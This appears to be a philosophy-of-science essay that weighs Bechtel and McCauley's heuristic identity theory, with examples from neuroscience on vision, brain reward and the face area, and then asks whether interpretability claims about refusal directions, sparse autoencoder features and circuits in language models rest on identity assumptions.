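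The difficulty remains when researchers intervene on the model. Suppose a direction at layer 15 is strongly active whenever a model treats a request as harmful, removing it makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse. One researcher says that judging a request harmful is the same thing as having this direction strongly active. Another says that the direction causes the judgement, which takes place in later layers. They then stop the direction from affecting the later layers, and the model complies. The first says that the model still judged the request harmful but could no longer act on it, while the second says that it never made the judgement. They agree about every activation and every word of output, so it is hard to see what further measurement could settle the matter.

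### Identities as premises

Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, reply that the objection misunderstands what identities are for, because they are "not the conclusions of scientific research but the premises". Scientists assume an identity early, as a hypothesis, and use it to decide what to investigate next, rather than collecting correlations and inferring the identity at the end.

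A detective who assumes the identity claim that the burglar is the gardener can infer, by Leibniz's law, that whatever is true of one is true of the other. If the burglar left large footprints, the gardener should have large feet, and if the gardener has a bad knee, the burglar cannot have climbed the wall. A detective who had noticed only that the burglaries happen on the gardener's working days would not have this reason to compare the gardener's feet with the footprints.

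If a psychological process is a brain process, whatever psychologists discover about it should also be true of the brain process, and vice versa. Bechtel and McCauley point out that scientists propose identities partly because the two descriptions do not yet match. Each mismatch gives researchers something to look for in the brain or in behaviour.

McCauley and Bechtel concede Kim's logical point that, if confirmation were all that mattered, an identity claim would have no advantage over a claim of correlation. They defend assuming an identity on the basis of the research it leads to. For example, cells in the brain area V4 respond to the wavelength of light. If processing information about wavelength is the same thing as normal activity in V4, particular kinds of damage there should cause particular abnormalities in colour vision. They add that finding such abnormalities would not establish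 the identity, or even show that V4 mainly processes colour, which researchers dispute. But the more such predictions succeed, the more reasonable it becomes to rely on the assumption.

This is a sensible account of how hypotheses gain support, but the prediction about V4 also follows from the weaker claim that seeing colours depends on what V4 does, so it doesn't require an identity claim. Whether scientists use identity claims or only claims of dependence is partly a historical question.

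### From one visual area to many

Bechtel and McCauley's main example is research on vision. In the late nineteenth century, most researchers placed the brain's visual centre in the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, because nerve pathways from the eyes lead there and damage to it impairs sight. David Ferrier, who had stimulated and damaged parts of monkeys' brains, placed it further forward, in the angular gyrus.

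Wounded soldiers provided some of the best evidence against Ferrier. New bullets in the Russo-Japanese War left some men blind in only part of their visual field. Tatsuji Inouye compared the wounds with the blind regions and worked out which part of the occipital lobe corresponds to each part of the visual field. Gordon Holmes and William Lister improved the map during the First World War.

The map showed where visual information arrives but not what the brain does with it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the area now called V1. They began with spots of light, which had worked for cells earlier in the pathway, and discovered by accident that the V1 cells responded to bars instead, many of them only to bars at a particular angle. This confirmed that V1 processes visual information but also showed that it does only an early part of that processing, as Hubel and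 Wiesel noted in 1968.

Hubel, Wiesel and other researchers later found more maps of the visual field in areas V2 and V3, cells that respond to the direction of motion in area MT, and cells that respond to particular shapes in the temporal lobe. By the 1990s they had distinguished more than thirty visual areas. The identity between visual processing and activity in V1 was therefore false, but according to Bechtel and McCauley, scientists replaced it with more detailed identities instead of giving up the strategy.

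These discoveries influenced psychology. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that visual information follows two pathways beyond V1, one for what an object is and the other for where it is. The psychologist Ulric Neisser used this to reconcile two approaches to perception. He proposed that James Gibson's theory, in which we see the layout of our surroundings directly, applied to the "where" pathway, and that object recognition, which involves more inference, belonged to the "what" pathway. He also proposed a third system for perceiving other people, and disagreed with some of the neuroscientists about which of the two pathways evolved first.

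McCauley and Bechtel contrast this with research in the tradition of David Marr, much of which treated vision as a problem of information processing and paid little attention to the brain. They say this research failed to discover some of the ideas that now guide the field.

The history is good evidence that psychology and neuroscience progress faster together, and that a bold hypothesis can be useful even if it is false. It is weaker evidence that research needs identity claims, because researchers who believed only that vision takes place in V1 would have had the same reasons to study brain wounds, record from cells and look for further areas when V1 turned out to do so little.

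### The "pleasure centre"

Heuristic identity theory (HIT) originally rested on only a few such histories. In *HIT and brain reward function*, Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017) tested it on another, the discovery of brain areas where electrical stimulation is rewarding. They expected this case to support the theory.

Two accidents started the research. In the early 1950s, Robert Heath's team at Tulane University stimulated the brains of patients with schizophrenia. Four patients stimulated in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, described feelings such as euphoria, but Heath was more interested in alertness and overlooked this. At McGill University, James Olds then aimed an electrode at a different part of a rat's brain, but the tip ended up near the septal area, and the rat behaved as if the stimulation were a reward.

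*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the experiments that followed. A rat could step on a pedal to shock its own brain for up to half a second. Without any shock, rats pressed the pedal about five times an hour or less after an hour in the box. With a rewarding shock, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 times at some electrode sites. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11.

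Wright and colleagues looked for identity claims in the scientific reports of the period and found none. Researchers claimed that reward correlates with activity in certain structures, that it has a location in the brain, and that stimulating certain areas produces it. Even Olds, who popularised the phrase "pleasure center", did not write that pleasure is activity in that area. The pattern continued in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers attributed reward first to the chemical noradrenaline and then to dopamine. One of them wrote that reward in a certain area has a "noradrenergic basis", which is much vaguer than saying that reward is the release of noradrenaline.

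Behaviourism was influential in the 1950s, so scientists might have thought in terms of identities but avoided mentioning mental states in print. Wright and colleagues think this unlikely, because Olds wrote freely about love, fear, pain and pleasure.

However, Olds's 1958 article reports an identity claim from an older theory he was arguing against. On this theory, hunger or injury causes a massive discharge of signals into the nervous system, and "this discharge is held to be the drive" that makes an animal act. Reward is then only a reduction of drive. If so, adding a massive input to the nervous system should not be rewarding, yet Olds's rats worked hard to get one. He concluded that the theory was wrong on this point.

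Before this research began, scientists had assumed that a psychological state was identical to a neural one, and that assumption exposed a psychological theory to a test with electrodes. This looks like a small success for Bechtel and McCauley, but a weaker theory, in which massive discharges merely cause drives, would have failed the same test. If reward is the reduction of a drive, such an input should still not be rewarding.

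### The face area and the dilemma

Defenders of heuristic identity theory also used the case of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues concluded from brain scans that this area is "selectively involved in the perception of faces". McCauley later wrote that they had identified face perception with activity there. Wright and colleagues object that the scientists made no such claim, and that Kanwisher still wrote of involvement in 2009. Researchers have since described a network of face-selective areas, which counts against an identity between face perception and activity in one area, but not against the claim that the area is selectively involved.

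An example from memory research has the same problem. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed that the left prefrontal cortex is more involved than the right in storing new events, and the right more involved in recalling them. Bechtel called this an exemplary heuristic identity claim. But the proposal is about how much each area is involved in a task, and identity does not come in degrees.

Wright and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If "identity" has its usual strict meaning, the theory misdescribes what these scientists did. If the word also covers correlation, location and causal role, the theory describes their work correctly, but it is no longer about identity and it obscures the differences between hypotheses that may play different parts in research.

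The first half of the dilemma depends heavily on what the scientists wrote, but people can reason from an assumption without stating it. A better test is whether the scientists drew conclusions that only an identity would justify. They do not seem to have done so in the cases of vision, reward and face perception, so Wright and colleagues are probably right about those cases.

Another of their objections is less convincing. Philosophers generally hold that if two things are identical, they are necessarily identical. Wright and colleagues argue that heuristic identities are provisional and usually false, so they cannot be identities. But a false identity claim is still an identity claim, as when a detective wrongly assumes that the burglar is the gardener.

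### Whether a localisation claim is an identity claim

Bechtel's later work suggests a way out of the dilemma. Wright and colleagues quote his claim that "localization claims are identity claims". He argues that scientists who localise an operation are saying that the same entity has a certain physical structure and performs that operation. If he is right, the literature on reward and faces contains many identity claims after all.

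Wright and colleagues reply that such claims only attribute an activity to a part. For example, certain dopamine neurons fire in bursts, but many other cells do too, so firing in bursts cannot be identical with being one of those neurons. Similarly, a follower of Descartes may say that the soul has its seat in the pineal gland without believing that the soul is a piece of the brain.

If exactly one part of a network retrieves facts, and that part is the feed-forward network in layer 5, then "the part that retrieves facts" and "the feed-forward network in layer 5" refer to the same thing. This identity is true, but it only identifies a part with itself under two descriptions. An identity theorist needs the retrieving, which is a process, to be identical with a process in the network, and knowing which part does the retrieving does not establish that.

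Even the modest identity claim requires that only one part perform the function. Hochman and colleagues found that models often have a second path to the same fact, so "the part that retrieves this fact" may often refer to nothing.

### Identity as the best explanation

Some philosophers, including Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, have argued that identity best explains a strong correlation. If the burglar is the gardener, that explains why the two are always in the same place. McCauley and Bechtel likewise say that correlations need explaining and that identities can explain them. Kim's objection doesn't refute this, because two hypotheses can fit the same observations and still differ in how well they explain them.

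For networks, the strength of the argument depends on which things are correlated. If a sparse autoencoder feature and a direction computed from averages always rise and fall together, they may be the same direction, and a researcher can check by comparing the two vectors. Nobody could compare a pain and a brain process so directly.

A correlation between true statements and a direction needs a different explanation, because the truth of a statement is not a state of the network. Perhaps tracking truth helped the model predict text during training.

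The hard case is a correlation between a direction and something psychological, such as judging a request harmful. Smart preferred to identify sensations with brain processes because the alternative required extra laws connecting the two. But a researcher who says that the direction at layer 15 causes a judgement in later layers needs no extra laws, because the network's weights already determine how one layer affects the next. So identity is not clearly the simpler explanation here.

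An identity can also follow from a definition. Wright and colleagues describe an argument open to traditional identity theorists: if a mental state is defined as whatever state has a certain property, and a neural state turns out to have that property, then the two are identical. For example, we could define a model's harm judgement as the one state that harmful requests produce and that leads to refusal. If a direction at layer 15 is the only state with this role, then having that direction is the harm judgement. This reasoning is valid, but experiments support only the premises about cause and uniqueness. Once researchers have established those premises, they learn nothing more about what the network will do by adding the identity.

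### The wording of interpretability papers

Interpretability papers seldom discuss identity in the philosophers' sense, but some of their wording suggests it. One can test how much depends on this wording by replacing each apparent identity with a weaker relation and checking which experiments and inferences remain valid. The four works below do not do this, and their authors might disagree with the results.

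*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as "the fundamental units of neural network representations", which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. Readers who accept this definition may take the "features" a researcher finds with a sparse autoencoder to be basic units that were in the network all along. Williams and colleagues object to the review's talk of "true, disentangled features" because it assumes that every network has one correct decomposition.

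A weaker definition would say that a feature is a unit that a stated method finds and that helps predict what the network does. Researchers could still do all the same experiments, including training autoencoders, describing the features, and strengthening or removing them. They would also have less reason to worry when a larger dictionary splits a feature into several. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study the same animal as an organism, a set of organs and a collection of cells, without asking which description is the real one. A feature for base64 text and separate features for its letters and digits could likewise be useful for different purposes.

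Without an identity claim, researchers cannot infer that a network does not represent a concept just because the concept is missing from a dictionary of its units. If a dictionary contained all of the network's fundamental units, and neither they nor their combinations represented an intention to deceive, it would follow that the network does not represent one. This conclusion does not follow when the dictionary contains only the units that one method found.

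*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) is about claims that researchers rely on without stating. With sparse autoencoders, they may assume that the method finds "the model's true feature basis rather than an arbitrary rotation", and that each feature corresponds to a single concept. With ablation, they may assume that it removes everything the network represents about the concept. With activation patching, they may assume that the components they changed account for all the causal pathways, and that changing them did not activate pathways that are normally dormant.

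The assumption about ablation would be justified if the representation of the concept were identical with the direction that researchers remove. Researchers are not entitled to take that identity for granted, but they can state and test the assumption without it. For example, they can train new probes after the ablation, as Harding's account requires, and check whether any still recovers the concept. If one does, some of the representation remains and the identity claim is false. If none does, they have evidence for the assumption.

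Barez and colleagues avoid the identity claim from the start. Although they define a feature by its relation to a concept, they treat the methods for finding features as "operational approximations" and take no position on the mathematical form of features. They also deny that a direction that steers refusal must capture all of refusal. They can still describe the usual experiments, because a direction only has to affect refusal to steer a model towards it, and only has to predict refusals to detect them. But under this wording, a low value along the direction does not show that the model has detected nothing wrong with a request.

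*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses "circuit identity" for a relation between circuits in different models. Its case study compares 1-back heads, which attend to the piece of text just before the current one, across models of the same design that differ in size or random seed. It argues that two circuits with the same function seem more alike if they also develop similarly during training. Because the circuits are in different models, they can only be the same type of circuit, not the same circuit. Saying that they "correspond in function and development" would be just as useful, and would still let researchers predict, for example, roughly when a similar head will appear in an unexamined model.

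If circuit A is of the same type as B, and B is of the same type as C, then A is of the same type as C. This kind of inference fails when sameness is replaced with correspondence by degree. Suppose that three directions lie in a plane, each 40 degrees from the next, and that a researcher counts two directions as shared when their cosine is at least 0.7. The first and second have a cosine of 0.77, as do the second and third, but the first and third have a cosine of only 0.17. A researcher who has compared model A with B and B with C therefore still has to compare A with C.

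### What an assumed identity would add

None of the experiments so far requires an identity claim, but Bechtel and McCauley's main claim was that identities help scientists think of new experiments. Suppose a researcher assumes that judging a request harmful is the same as having a high value along a direction *v* at layer 15. This assumption leads to many predictions, each of which also follows from a more limited claim.

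| Prediction from the identity | More limited claim that also gives it |
|---|---|
| Raising the value makes the model judge a harmless request harmful. | A high value is sufficient for the judgement. |
| Removing *v* removes the judgement completely. | The judgement depends on *v*, with no backup. |
| If the value rises halfway through a request, the model makes the judgement at that point. | The judgement begins when the value rises. |
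| If *v* also makes the model's replies more formal, so does the judgement. | The judgement has the same side effects as *v*. |

None of these experiments requires the identity. Its advantage is that it covers properties the researcher has not yet thought about. Suppose someone discovers that the model often complies with harmful requests written as poems. If the model complies because it fails to judge the poems harmful, the identity implies that the value along *v* should be low for these poems. A correlation measured only on ordinary prose would give researchers no particular reason to expect this.

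If the value were as high for poems as for prose, the model might judge the poems harmful while something in later layers prevents it from refusing. Or *v* might track harmful subjects rather than the judgement, in which case the identity is false. The researcher could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model whether each poem is harmful and then tracing what happens after layer 15. A mismatch between the two descriptions can thus guide research, as Bechtel and McCauley say it does in neuroscience.

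An identity claim is also easier to refute than most claims that scientists make. If researchers had said only that V1 is involved in vision, the discovery of thirty more visual areas would not have contradicted them. Similarly, the claim that a direction is "involved in refusal" would remain true if the direction accounted for only 5% of the model's refusals. But one refusal that the direction does not explain can refute the assumption that the direction is the whole of the model's harm judgement.

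However, this benefit comes from saying exactly how much the direction explains. A researcher could instead claim that the model refuses a request only when the value along *v* exceeds some threshold. That claim is just as easy to refute, and it leaves open what a judgement is. For most purposes such a claim is better, because readers can see which experiment would test it.

Assuming an identity is riskier when the research is meant to support a decision. A developer might remove *v*, see the model comply with every request in a test set, and announce that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The test shows only that the model did not refuse those requests. The model may still distinguish them by other means, and later training might restore the refusals. Bechtel and McCauley would presumably object to the announcement, since they insist that identities in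 science are hypotheses. An interpretability researcher who wants to use an identity claim could write "we assume for now that the harm judgement is *v*" and state which result would lead them to drop the assumption.
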